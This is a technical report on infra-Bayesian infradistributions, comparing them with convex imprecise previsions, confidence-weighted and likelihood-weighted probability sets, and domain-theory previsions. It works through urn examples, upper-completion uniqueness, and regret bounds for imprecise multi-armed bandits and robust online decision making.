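The posterior for g = 1/2 is f(R)/2 + min(f(B), 1/2). Its two a-measures have λ = 1/2 with b = 1/2, and λ = 3/2 with b = 0, so it is neither C-additive, homogenous nor cohomogenous. We can't avoid this by putting its values on a different scale, because the preferences themselves don't fit. A bet of 1 on red and a bet of 1 on black have equal values. A homogenous functional would preserve this tie if we halved both bets. A cohomogenous one would preserve it if we halved the distance of every payoff from 1, and a C-additive one would preserve it if we added the same amount to every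 payoff. All three changes break the tie:

| Change to both bets | Value of the bet on red | Value of the bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| halve every payoff | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| halve every payoff's distance from 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| add 1/2 to every payoff | 5/4 | 3/4 |

### A penalty for each distribution

The C-additive class has an exact precedent within Walley's own framework. Pelessoni and Vicig (2003), in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, define a convex lower prevision by a betting test. For any gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ with prices and any stakes sᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1,

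sup over ω of { Σ sᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − h(fᵢ)] − [f₀(ω) − h(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

Walley's coherence uses the same test but allows any nonnegative stakes, including the stake on f₀. Convexity requires the purchases to add up to the same total stake as the one sale. A person can therefore offer 1/15 for a tenth of a bet without having to offer 2/3 for the whole bet. The word "convex" refers to the stakes, and the functional itself is concave. A convex lower prevision is centered if it also gives the zero gamble the price 0.

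On a linear space of gambles that contains the constants, Pelessoni and Vicig show that h is a convex lower prevision exactly when it is monotone and concave and satisfies h(f + c) = h(f) + c. Centering adds the condition h(0) = 0, which then gives h(1) = 1. These are the conditions for a C-additive infradistribution, apart from continuity and compact almost-support. The Lipschitz condition follows from monotonicity and the equation for constants, as it did for coherent lower previsions.

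Their envelope theorem attaches a penalty α(μ) to each probability in some set:

h(f) = min over μ of { μ(f) + α(μ) }.

The prevision is centered exactly when the smallest penalty is 0. If every penalty is 0, the result reduces to Walley's lower envelope theorem. In infra-Bayesian terms, the penalty α(μ) is the constant term b of an a-measure with mass 1. Pelessoni and Vicig also describe the set of all pairs (μ, r) such that μ(f) + r ≥ h(f) for every gamble f with a price. For a C-additive infradistribution on a finite space, this set is H itself.

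Suppose a witness says that the urn has no yellow balls, and we trust the witness up to a point. We could give the composition without yellow balls a penalty of 0 and the one without black balls a penalty of 1/6:

q(f) = min( f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B), f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(Y) + 1/6 ).

A bet of s on black is then worth min(2s/3, 1/6). For stakes up to 1/4, this is what the bet would be worth if the witness were right. For larger stakes, the value stays at 1/6, the penalty on the composition with no black balls. A constant c still has the value c, because the second term becomes c plus the penalty, which is never less than c. An ordinary credal set would have to either include the composition with no black balls, making every bet on black worth 0, or leave it out, making every bet on black worth two thirds of its stake.

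Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement* explains why prices might not scale with quantity. An owner who has to sell a large holding of an asset quickly may get less per unit than the current price for a small amount, a problem called liquidity risk. The same formula represents variational preferences in economics and, with the sign reversed, the convex risk measures that Föllmer and Schied studied in finance in 2002.

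The betting test is weak without centering. Pelessoni and Vicig give the example of an assessor who collects estimates from several experts, subtracts a safety margin from each, and takes the minimum. The result is convex, but it assigns a negative value to the zero gamble. A convex prevision whose domain includes the zero gamble avoids sure loss exactly when its value there is at most 0, so a negative value is less serious than a positive one, which incurs sure loss. Pelessoni and Vicig still regard any nonzero price for the zero gamble as unreasonable, so they recommend the centered class.

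Their theory can also repair some lists of prices for which Walley's natural extension returns infinity. Jack's first offers, 5,000 euros and 5,500 euros for the two game-show prizes, led to a sure loss. The convex natural extension again uses stakes that sum to 1, so nobody can multiply the loss without limit. Its value for the zero gamble is the least amount that Jack must subtract from each offer to avoid a sure loss. This amount is 2,500/9, or about 278 euros, which is his sure loss if he buys four ninths of the first prize and five ninths of the second at his original prices. After the correction he offers about 4,722 and 5,222 euros.

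On finite outcome spaces, centered convex lower previsions on all gambles are exactly the C-additive infradistributions. On infinite spaces, the two differ in the same ways as coherent lower previsions and crisp infradistributions. Pelessoni and Vicig allow any bounded gambles, lower previsions defined on only a few of them, and probabilities that are only finitely additive, while an infradistribution must have compact almost-support.

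### Conditioning with penalties

Pelessoni and Vicig (2005), in *Uncertainty modelling and conditioning with convex imprecise previsions*, extended their theory to conditional prices and studied how the generalized Bayes rule applies to it. The rule sets the price c of f given E so that h(1_E·(f − c)) = 0. With penalties, the value of this deal under μ is μ(E)·(μ(f|E) − c) + α(μ), which is 0 when c = μ(f|E) + α(μ)/μ(E). If every μ gives E positive probability, the conditional price is the lowest of these:

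h(f|E) = min over μ of { μ(f|E) + α(μ)/μ(E) }.

In *Williams Coherence and Beyond*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2009) prove that this formula gives a convex conditional prevision whenever the minimum (or infimum) is finite and every probability μ gives every conditioning event positive probability. The prevision is centered if the smallest value of α(μ)/μ(E) is 0 for every E. They also give an envelope theorem that covers conditioning events of probability zero, but they say it is much harder to use.

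The penalty grows most for distributions that made the observation unlikely. Suppose we start with q and learn that the ball isn't yellow. The composition without black balls gave this report a probability of only 1/3, so its penalty rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The conditional price is

min( f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B), f(R) + 1/2 ),

and a bet on black rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Under the original credal set, which has no penalties, generalized Bayes leaves that bet at 0. An unequal penalty therefore lets evidence favour some distributions over others, which conditioning every member of a credal set doesn't do.

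The rule still isn't dynamically consistent, because with zero penalties it is generalized Bayes, which reversed the plan to bet on black.

### Weights on distributions

Variable mass also has precedents. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, study preferences that assign each probability μ a degree of confidence φ(μ) between 0 and 1. The decision maker discards probabilities whose confidence is below a positive threshold α₀ and ranks options by

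min over μ with φ(μ) ≥ α₀ of μ(f) / φ(μ),

where f is the option's payoff in utility. If payoffs are at least 0, dividing by a low confidence raises the expected payoff, so that probability is less likely to determine the minimum.

This is a homogenous infradistribution with λ = 1/φ(μ) and b = 0, restricted to nonnegative payoffs. Normalisation requires that some probability have confidence 1, so the smallest mass is 1. The threshold keeps the masses at or below 1/α₀, which makes h Lipschitz. Conversely, the mass in any homogenous infradistribution is bounded above, so we can define the confidence of each μ as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest mass paired with that μ.

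Kosoy and Appel extend the formula to negative payoffs, where low confidence has the opposite effect. In the urn posterior for g = 0, the composition without black balls has mass 1 and confidence 1, and the one without yellow balls has mass 3 and confidence 1/3. The low-confidence composition never determines the value of a nonnegative gamble, but it gives a sure loss of 1 the value −3. It also has the lower confidence even though it made the observation certain. For a crisp prior, the g = 0 update always assigns μ the confidence h(1_E)/μ(E), which is lower when μ gave the observation a higher probability.

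Cohomogenous infradistributions have weights that follow the evidence. Halpern and Leung, in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), give each probability a weight w(μ) of at most 1. The regret of an option in a given outcome is the difference between the best payoff available there and the option's own payoff. They choose the option for which the largest product of weight and expected regret is smallest. If the best available payoff is 1 in every outcome, the regret of f is 1 − f, and this rule ranks options in the same way as

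h(f) = 1 − max over μ of w(μ)·μ(1 − f).

Multiplying this out gives the minimum of w(μ)·μ(f) + 1 − w(μ), so λ = w(μ) and b = 1 − w(μ). This is a cohomogenous infradistribution if the highest weight is 1. The match can fail for other menus, because regret depends on the available options and h doesn't.

The coin-toss functional k has this form, with weight 1 on the composition without black balls and 1/2 on the one without yellow balls. The 1/2 was originally the chance that the draw goes ahead, with a payment of 1 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the composition without yellow balls half the weight of the other, with no coin toss involved, would rank all gambles the same way.

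Halpern and Leung update by multiplying each weight by the probability μ assigned to the observation, then rescaling so that the highest weight is again 1. The g = 1 update does the same to the masses of a cohomogenous infradistribution. Restricting λμ to E leaves mass λμ(E), which the update divides by P_g(E), the largest of these masses. In the urn, the composition without yellow balls keeps weight 1, and the one without black balls gets weight 1/3. The statistician Marco Cattaneo proposed a related criterion in 2007, which multiplies the loss under each probability model by the model's relative likelihood and minimises the largest result.

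These weighted models have one free number, λ, for each probability, and λ determines b. In finance, El Karoui and Ravanelli's cash-subadditive risk measures (2009) combine a separate penalty with masses of any size up to 1, which can represent discount factors. The g = 1/2 posterior is outside this class too, because one of its masses is 3/2.

### How much of the December 2020 claim holds

Kosoy and Appel's remark about earlier work was mistaken, even though they qualified it with "doesn't seem". Pelessoni and Vicig had presented centered convex previsions at the main conference on imprecise probability seventeen years earlier, and these match the C-additive class exactly on finite spaces. The weighted models come from decision theory and statistics, so they count against the remark only if we read "imprecise probability" broadly.

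The claim that consistent updating requires more than credal sets is stronger. Hanany and Klibanoff had to give up part of the advance ranking to keep credal sets. The broken ties in the table show that penalties alone would not preserve that ranking, nor would weights alone in either form.

Variable mass is necessary because the infra-Bayesian update divides every distribution by the same number, P_g(E), to preserve their ranking. Pelessoni and Vicig's rule, like Walley's, instead divides each distribution μ by its own μ(E), which can change which distribution gives the minimum. For a crisp prior, the infra-Bayesian update leaves a mass of μ(E)/P_g(E) on E. This exceeds 1 when μ gave the observation a higher probability than P_g(E), as the composition without yellow balls does when g = 1/2.

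### Two added outcomes

We can also turn many infradistributions back into credal sets by adding two outcomes. Suppose λ + b ≤ K at every minimal point, for some finite K. Call the new outcomes "zero" and "one". Extend each gamble f to a gamble f⁺ that pays 0 on "zero" and 1 on "one", whatever f is. For each minimal point (m, b), define a probability p on the larger set as follows:

- on the original outcomes, p is m/K, with total probability λ/K;
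- "one" has probability b/K;
- "zero" has the remaining probability, 1 − (λ + b)/K.

None of these numbers is negative, and they add up to 1. The expectation of f⁺ under p is (m(f) + b)/K. If h⁺ is the lower envelope of all these probabilities, then

h(f) = K·h⁺(f⁺).

So h is K times a coherent lower prevision, applied only to gambles with fixed payoffs on the two added outcomes. Scaling fails for h because doubling f leaves the payoff on "one" at 1. Kosoy and Appel already use one such outcome in their work on products, where they treat an a-measure as an ordinary measure on a space with an extra point that carries b. Adding the second outcome and dividing by K turns these measures into probability measures.

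For the g = 1/2 posterior, K = 3/2. The a-measure with λ = b = 1/2 becomes a probability of 1/3 each for red, "one" and "zero". The a-measure with λ = 3/2 becomes a probability of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. These are the two original compositions of the urn, except that the probability of 2/3 on yellow is now divided equally between "one" and "zero". This division preserves the expected payoff, because a yellow ball paid 1/2 and an equal chance of 1 or 0 also has an expected payoff of 1/2.

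The same thing happens whenever we update a crisp infradistribution with g between 0 and 1. Each μ sends μ(1_E^c·g) of its probability outside E to "one" and the rest to "zero". If h(1_E^c·g) = 0, we can take K = 1/P_g(E), and h⁺ is the prior with the excluded outcomes relabelled. Otherwise, the update also subtracts h(1_E^c·g) from every constant term before rescaling. The constant term is therefore the expected payoff from the outcomes that the observation excluded, apart from this subtraction and the rescaling.

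The two outcomes also distinguish the classes:

| Class | Probability of the original outcomes | Added outcomes needed | Closest earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| crisp | 1 | none | coherent lower previsions |
| C-additive | 1/K for every p | both, in an uncertain proportion | centered convex lower previsions |
| homogenous | varies | "zero" only | Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence functions |
| cohomogenous | varies, with K = 1 | "one" only | Halpern and Leung's weighted probabilities |
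| general | varies | both | cash-subadditive risk measures, if all masses are at most 1 |

K has to be finite, but some infradistributions have no finite K, because the Lipschitz condition bounds the masses but not the constant terms. One example has two outcomes and gives the distribution with probability p on the first outcome a constant term, or penalty, of 1/p − 1, for every p above 0. This infradistribution is C-additive. A bet of s on the first outcome is worth the minimum of ps + 1/p − 1 over p, which is s for stakes up to 1 and 2√s − 1 for larger ones. A stake of 100 is worth 19, with the minimum at p = 1/10 and a penalty of 9, and a stake of 10,000 is worth 199, with a penalty of 99. The penalty at the minimum grows without limit as the stake grows, so no finite K covers all the penalties.

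This matters only for unlimited payoffs. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], then h(f) is at most h(1) = 1, while an a-measure with b above 1 gives every such gamble a value above 1. We can discard those a-measures without changing any value. The rest have b at most 1 and mass at most the Lipschitz constant L, so K = L + 1 is large enough. A similar argument works for any fixed range of payoffs, with a larger K.

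When the range of payoffs is fixed, an agent could therefore use a credal set over the original and added outcomes instead of a-measures. The agent would have to keep the payoffs on the added outcomes fixed, since changing them would amount to changing the plan for the branch that didn't happen.

### When a value is not a price

The value h(f) can be a buying price in Walley's sense only if h(c) = c for every constant c. The posterior for g = 1/2 assigns the value 3/8 to a sure payoff of 1/4, so anyone who paid that much would certainly lose 1/8. It also assigns 3/2 to a sure payoff of 2, though nobody should refuse to pay 1.6 for a certain 2. Because h is concave with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, its value can be too high only for constants between 0 and 1, and too low only for constants outside that range.

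In *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2016) weaken the betting test further by allowing only one purchase and one sale, at equal stakes. They show that even this condition implies h(f + c) = h(f) + c on a linear space containing the constants. Variable mass is therefore incompatible with reading h as a list of prices, even if h need not be concave.

We can still calculate buying prices from h. Suppose a person has nothing at stake on the remaining outcomes and considers paying p for f. The purchase leaves f − p, so they should accept if h(f − p) is at least h(0) = 0. Under an a-measure with positive mass, f − p is worth λ(μ(f) − p) + b, which is nonnegative exactly when p ≤ μ(f) + b/λ. (An a-measure with zero mass places no limit on the price, because its b is at least 1.) The highest acceptable price is therefore

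inf over (λμ, b) in H with λ > 0 of { μ(f) + b/λ }.

This is a centered convex lower prevision with penalty b/λ, even if h isn't C-additive. For the g = 1/2 posterior, it equals min(f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B), f(R) + 1). A bet on black is worth 1/2, but the person would pay up to 2/3 for it. At a price of 0.6, buying it leaves −0.6 on red and 0.4 on black, which is worth −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1.

Calculating prices this way also recovers Walley's conditional values from the infra-Bayesian update. If h is crisp and E has positive lower probability, updating with g = 0 gives f − p the posterior value h(1_E·(f − p))/h(1_E). The highest acceptable price p therefore satisfies h(1_E·(f − p)) = 0, which is the generalized Bayes rule. In the urn, the g = 0 posterior values a bet on red at 1, but the most a person should pay for it is 1/3, as in Walley's theory. At any higher price, the composition without yellow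 balls, which has mass 3, gives the purchase a negative value. The August 2020 definition can't give this price because it doesn't allow negative payoffs, and f − p takes negative values.

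## What the upper completion does

The constant term and the variable mass allow infradistributions to produce functionals h that no credal set can. Upper completion, the remaining difference from credal sets, does not change h. It singles out one representative among the many sets of a-measures that give the same h.

For the urn, h is the same whether we use the two extreme compositions, all 61 possible compositions, or the whole line segment of distributions between the extremes. Adding an extreme composition with a constant term of 5 wouldn't change any value either. Kosoy and Appel wanted hypotheses that behave identically to be the same mathematical object, so they use the largest set with a given h. Since h is a minimum, adding a point leaves h unchanged if, for every gamble, the set already contains a member whose value is at least as low. The payoffs we allow determine which points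 pass this test. Proofs and examples without a named source are this report's own.

### When payoffs can be any bounded function

We form the upper completion of a set by adding to its members pairs (m, b) that satisfy m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every gamble f we allow, so the addition never lowers a value. Here m may be a signed measure, which can be negative on some outcomes.

The December definition allows all bounded continuous payoffs. If m isn't zero, some payoff f has m(f) < 0, and multiplying f by a large enough number makes m(f) + b negative. So m must be zero and b at least 0, and upper completion only raises constant terms.

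The completed set H is therefore the epigraph of a function β, meaning the set of all (m, b) with b ≥ β(m). Here β(m) is the smallest constant paired with the measure m in H, or infinity if m does not occur in H. The minimal points of H are the points on the graph of β.

For the original urn, β is 0 on the credal set and infinite elsewhere. For the functional q, which represents a witness we only partly trust, the penalty is 1/6 for the composition without black balls and 0 for the one without yellow balls. If t is the probability of black, β falls along a straight line from 1/6 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 2/3, and H contains everything on or above that line.

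We can think of β as the lowest list of penalties that gives h. Suppose a list α also gives h, so that h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + α(m) over m. Then α(m) ≥ h(f) − m(f) for every m and f. By the earlier duality formula, β(m) is the supremum of these lower bounds over f, so α is never below β. For example, we could give the balanced urn a penalty of 1/10 and both extreme compositions a penalty of 0. The balanced urn is an even mixture of the extremes, so its penalty doesn't affect h, and its penalty under β is 0. The same representative is called the minimal penalty function in the finance literature on convex risk measures.

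### When payoffs lie between 0 and 1

The August definition allows only payoffs in [0, 1], so more pairs pass the test. Let N be the total size of the negative part of m. The worst gamble for (m, b) pays 1 where m is negative and 0 where it is positive, which gives a value of b − N. (If that gamble isn't continuous, continuous gambles come arbitrarily close to this value.) The pair is safe to add exactly when b ≥ N. Kosoy and Appel call such a pair an sa-measure, and their August completion adds all sa-measures to every member of the set.

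Let δ_x be the point mass at x, which values a gamble f at f(x). The pair (δ_y − δ_x, 1) is an sa-measure because its constant term, 1, offsets the measure's negative part, which has size 1. Adding this pair to (δ_x, 0) gives (δ_y, 1), whose value f(y) + 1 is never below f(x) when payoffs lie in [0, 1]. With a payoff of 5 at x and 0 at y, (δ_y, 1) would be worth 1 and (δ_x, 0) would be worth 5, so the December completion doesn't add (δ_y, 1).

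(δ_x, 0) and (δ_y, 1) are a-measures, but their difference isn't. Appel gave this example when a reader asked why the theory needs signed measures if the minimal points can't contain them. Without sa-measures, the completion would miss some a-measures that can't lower any value. The August completion also adds points with partly negative measures, such as (δ_x − δ_y, 1). These don't change any value, because some minimal point always has a value at least as low. If a minimal point had a partly negative measure, raising a payoff could lower h.

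Restricting payoffs to [0, 1] can also make a penalized composition redundant. The two extreme compositions of the urn differ only in whether a probability of 2/3 goes to black or to yellow, so their expected payoffs differ by at most 2/3. If one has no penalty and the other has a penalty of 2/3 or more, the second never has the lower value. The penalty in q is only 1/6, so either composition can have the lower value, depending on the payoffs.

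### The same urn with different payoff ranges

Between the two definitions lies the case of bounded payoffs that are at least 0. The pairs that are safe to add are then exactly the a-measures, with a nonnegative measure and a nonnegative constant. The posteriors after "not yellow" show how much the range matters:

| Update | Minimal points, all bounded payoffs | Minimal points, payoffs ≥ 0 | Minimal points, payoffs in [0, 1] |
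|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | (δ_R + sδ_B, 0) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 | (δ_R, 0) | (δ_R, 0) |
| g = 1/2 | (½δ_R + sδ_B, (1 − s)/2) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 | same as for all bounded payoffs | same as for all bounded payoffs |
| g = 1 | (⅓δ_R + sδ_B, 2/3 − s) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2/3 | same as for all bounded payoffs | (⅓δ_R + ⅔δ_B, 0) |

With g = 0, the functional on all bounded payoffs is f(R) + 2·min(f(B), 0). If the payoff on black can't be negative, the second term is zero and the functional is just f(R). The upper completion already includes (δ_R + sδ_B, 0), because it is the sum of (δ_R, 0) and the a-measure (sδ_B, 0).

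With g = 1, the functional on all bounded payoffs is f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), 1). The cap of 1 has no effect if payoffs stay in [0, 1]. Adding (−⅔δ_B, 2/3) to (⅓δ_R + ⅔δ_B, 0) gives (⅓δ_R, 2/3). The added term is an sa-measure but not an a-measure, so the redundant points disappear only in the last column. In the posterior for g = 1/2, every minimal point remains, because even on [0, 1] black pays less than 1/2 in some gambles and more in others.

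Kosoy and Appel changed their choice of completion about three times. The one they chose in December makes minimal points easy to find and removes signed measures from H.

### Why the representative is unique

Kosoy and Appel prove that the August completion adds every point that leaves h unchanged. The main step uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to show that adding any point outside a closed, convex completed set would change h.

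- Some linear functional L has a lower value at M than anywhere in the set.
- L can't be negative on an sa-measure. If it were, we could add larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure without leaving the set, and L would fall without limit.
- Up to a positive factor, L must then have the form m(f) + b for a continuous f. If f(x) were below 0, L would be negative at (δ_x, 0). If f(x) were above 1, L would be negative at (−δ_x, 1). Both pairs are sa-measures, so f has payoffs in [0, 1].

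M gives the gamble f a lower value than any member of the set does, so adding M to the set would change h. Therefore, if two completed sets differ, some gamble has different values under them.

By a second theorem, every member of a nonempty closed set of sa-measures is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure. The minimal points alone therefore determine h, and their upper completion is the same as that of the original set. The proof in the August version uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. In the December version, we instead lower the constant term of (m, b) until it reaches β(m).

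Kosoy and Appel describe these results as fairly elementary and expect that someone has already proved them in greater generality in convex analysis. They say they use the word "theorem" to mark the results as important, not necessarily as original.

The correspondence between sets and functionals needs more care when the outcome space isn't compact. Appel later found that the December proof used the wrong topology on the space of gambles, and corrected the proof. His example is the functional on the natural numbers that takes the limit inferior of the payoffs, the smallest value that infinitely many of them approach. It is monotone, concave and Lipschitz, and it sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

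But no a-measure (m, b) gives every gamble a value at least as high as its limit inferior. Since m is finite and countably additive, its mass beyond some number N is less than 1/2. A gamble that pays a > 0 beyond N and nothing before has limit inferior a, but its value under (m, b) is less than a/2 + b, which is below a once a > 2b. The set that should represent the limit inferior functional is therefore empty. The compact almost-support condition excludes this case.

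### Earlier representatives of the same kind

Walley's theorem requires only closed convex sets, because one probability distribution can't dominate another. If μ(f) ≥ ν(f) for every f with payoffs in [0, 1], applying the inequality to 1 − f gives μ(f) ≤ ν(f), so μ = ν. This argument fails for measures with different total masses, because it relies on μ(1) = ν(1). For example, δ_R + 2δ_B dominates δ_R on nonnegative payoffs.

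Sets of desirable gambles have a similar closure rule for gambles. By de Cooman's axioms, anyone who accepts a gamble f must also accept any gamble that pays at least as much in every outcome. With finitely many outcomes, this rule forces the compatible linear functionals to be nonnegative measures, because they can't give a bet on an outcome a negative value. In the uniqueness proof above, measures and gambles exchange roles, and closure under sa-measures forces the compatible linear functionals to be gambles with payoffs in [0, 1].

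The closest precedent comes from domain theory, which uses ordered and topological spaces to model the meaning of computer programs. Some programs choose partly at random and partly in ways that their specification leaves open. Regina Tix, Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin modelled such programs with convex sets of valuations, which resemble measures but assign mass only to open sets. Jean Goubault-Larrecq instead used functionals, which he called previsions. A prevision assigns a value to each suitable nonnegative payoff function, and scaling the function scales its value by the same factor.

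*Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) relates the two approaches, using a separation theorem of Keimel's where the argument above uses Hahn–Banach. Domain theory calls superlinear previsions "upper" and sublinear ones "lower", so Walley's lower previsions, which are superlinear, correspond to its upper previsions.

In this field, the standard representative is a saturated set, which contains every point above any of its members. One point is above another if it belongs to every open set that contains the other. Suppose a program has two possible states, "no output yet" and "finished", with "finished" above the other. An allowed payoff is never lower for "finished" than for "no output yet", so the set containing only "no output yet" has the same minimum payoff as the set containing both states. The set containing both is saturated, so it is the standard representative.

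*Complete Quasi-Metrics for Hyperspaces, Continuous Valuations, and Previsions* (2017) proves that, on a broad class of spaces called sober, each worst case of this kind is the minimum over exactly one nonempty compact saturated set of outcomes. These worst cases are the counterparts of sharp infradistributions.

One valuation is "above" another if it gives at least as much mass to every open set. In the urn example, a saturated set that contains δ_R must also contain δ_R + 2δ_B. Saturation is the upper completion for nonnegative payoffs, without the constant term. Using valuations instead of measures makes little difference here, because on Polish spaces valuations extend to measures and measures restrict to valuations. *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025) gives general conditions for both.

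*Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024) distinguishes normalised, subnormalised and unrestricted superlinear previsions. On a compact metric space, the normalised ones match crisp infradistributions, and the unrestricted ones include the homogenous infradistributions for payoffs of at least 0. The paper also says that superlinear previsions have long been known to form a monad, which is a structure for chaining computations. Appel later found that infradistributions form one too.

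The coin-toss functional k doesn't scale with the stake, so no prevision can match it unless we add the outcome "one" to carry the constant term. Conversely, domain theory covers previsions that aren't infradistributions. *Just Previsions* (2026) studies previsions that need be neither superlinear nor sublinear, and represents them by sets of previsions that are. The Choquet integral for the two coins of unknown dependence is a prevision of this more general kind.

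### A canonical form that makes intersections work

Upper completion adds no expressive power, because the original set and its completion have the same h, but it makes hypotheses simpler to compare. One infradistribution never gives a lower value than another exactly when its completed set is contained in the other's. Kosoy and Appel's supremum can therefore be an intersection, but only if we complete the sets first.

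Suppose we combine the original urn with q. Every composition has a penalty of 0 under the original urn, and q is never lower than the original h, so the supremum of the two should be q. Without upper completion, the two line segments of a-measures meet only at the composition with no yellow balls, where both penalties are 0. If we used their intersection, we would be certain of that composition and would value a bet of 1 on black at 2/3. With upper completion, the sets intersect in the set for q, which gives the bet its correct value of 1/6.

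The payoff range has a larger effect, because it determines which hypotheses count as the same. With payoffs in [0, 1], the posterior for g = 0 is identical to certainty that the ball is red, and the point (δ_R + 2δ_B, 0), which limited the buying price of a bet on red to 1/3, is no longer minimal.

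## Which of these models the learning results use

The regret bounds that Kosoy has published with various co-authors since 2024 use only credal sets as hypotheses. They don't use the constant term or variable mass, even though Kosoy and Appel developed infradistributions for agents that learn. Regret is what a learner could have guaranteed itself had it known the right hypothesis from the start, minus what it earns. One group has built an agent that stores constant terms, but its experiments don't test what those terms add. Calculations and arguments without a named source are again this report's own.

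### A credal set for each arm

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, called arms, whose rewards the learner doesn't know. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and a 2025 journal article with the same title replace that distribution with a credal set. On each round, the learner picks an arm x, and an adversary who has seen the history can pick any distribution from the credal set H(x). An arm's value is its lower prevision, the lowest expected reward over H(x). Regret over N rounds is N times the value of the best arm, minus the lowest expected total reward the learner's algorithm gets against any such adversary.

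Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights anew each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how these divide between the beach and the cinema, and the lights may affect the division. The trips resemble the urn, where the total number of black and yellow balls is known but the split isn't. A stochastic bandit can't describe a split that keeps changing. Regret bounds for ordinary adversarial bandits need either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary regularly with the arm, but drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light passes some length. Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √N over N days, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per day tends to 0. The thesis also covers the case where the best arm beats the others by a positive gap, and regret then grows only about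 as fast as log N.

These bounds hold only for crisp infradistributions whose credal sets are affine, meaning that each set contains every distribution whose averages satisfy certain linear equations. The original urn's set is affine because it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3. The witness's report that at least 30 balls are red is an inequality, so the set it produces isn't affine. Kosoy notes that hypotheses that only put an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

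A version without randomness shows why equations help. Suppose the hypotheses are vectors in a d-dimensional space, and each outcome gives a linear equation that the true hypothesis must satisfy. In each round, the learner picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those not yet refuted, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. If the reward is at least as high as guaranteed, the round adds no regret, because the true hypothesis is also unrefuted and so its guaranteed reward is no higher. If the reward is lower, the outcome refutes the chosen hypothesis, and the equation from that outcome removes at least one dimension from the remaining space. The reward can therefore fall below the guarantee at most d times. If outcomes gave inequalities instead, each might remove only a thin slice of the space, and this argument would give no such limit.

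With random outcomes, the bounds also depend on two quantities that Kosoy's post *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* calls the generalized sine and the generalized condition number. Neither appears in the classical theory.

### Why no constant term appears

Under a known hypothesis H, the adversary chooses anew after every history, so the set of distributions over whole sequences is rectangular. On rectangular sets, the generalized Bayes rule keeps later choices consistent with the plan, so a maximin agent who knows H needs no off-event payoffs. A learner who doesn't know H follows an algorithm that is fixed in advance and judged as a whole. The algorithm narrows down the hypotheses statistically, without updating an infradistribution.

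A prior over hypotheses doesn't change this if the agent chooses its whole policy before the first observation. The prior mixes the hypotheses, and a mixture of crisp infradistributions is crisp. Introductory treatments of infra-Bayesian learning also use credal sets, to keep the exposition simple, and they include a theorem about such priors. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies has regret that tends to 0 for every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The theorem states that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives each member positive weight, policies optimal for the prior also learn the class.

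### Beyond bandits

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to decisions with richer observations. An action can be a policy for a whole episode and an outcome can be everything that happens in it, so the framework includes episodic reinforcement learning. The announcement, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, equates the paper's "robust" setting with the infra-Bayesian one. Every model in the framework still assigns each action a credal set.

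They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure by Foster and colleagues of how hard a class of models is to learn. The learner has a current belief about what each action produces. A good choice of action either earns nearly as much as a rival model promises or yields evidence that separates that model from the belief. With credal sets, this separation has a direction. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is

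max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

where D is a distance between distributions. It is 0 when Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, the distance from the balanced urn to the original urn's credal set is 0, because the original urn could produce the same draws indefinitely. The distance in the other direction is positive.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds don't match, but they determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of time with an exponent below 1. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of n steps, their bound is of order n·√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. Tian and colleagues proved a bound of order n²·(SAT²)^(1/3) in 2021. The new expression is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/n⁶. Appel and Kosoy also prove that the hardest beliefs for their coefficient assign each action a single distribution, so proofs of upper bounds need not consider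 imprecise beliefs. They don't address how long the computations take.

### Fast algorithms, and a penalty in the score

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a special case with a polynomial-time learner. Arms and outcomes lie in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The solution set of these equations must not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball. Regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on the √T rate because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits.

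Their first algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of arm–outcome combinations that the data support. It scores each arm by the worst outcome inside the ellipsoid and achieves regret of order T^(2/3). The improved version, which they credit to the language model GPT-6 Astra working from their notes, replaces the hard boundary with a penalty. The score of arm x is

min over outcomes y of { r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y) },

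where r is the reward and p is small for combinations close to those already observed. (Here λ is a fixed number, not a mass.) The learner repeats the best-scoring arm until the evidence for updating p is strong enough. There are about log T such blocks, each costing about λ, plus a cost of about 1/λ per round. The total is roughly λ·log T + T/λ, and setting λ near √T gives the stated rate.

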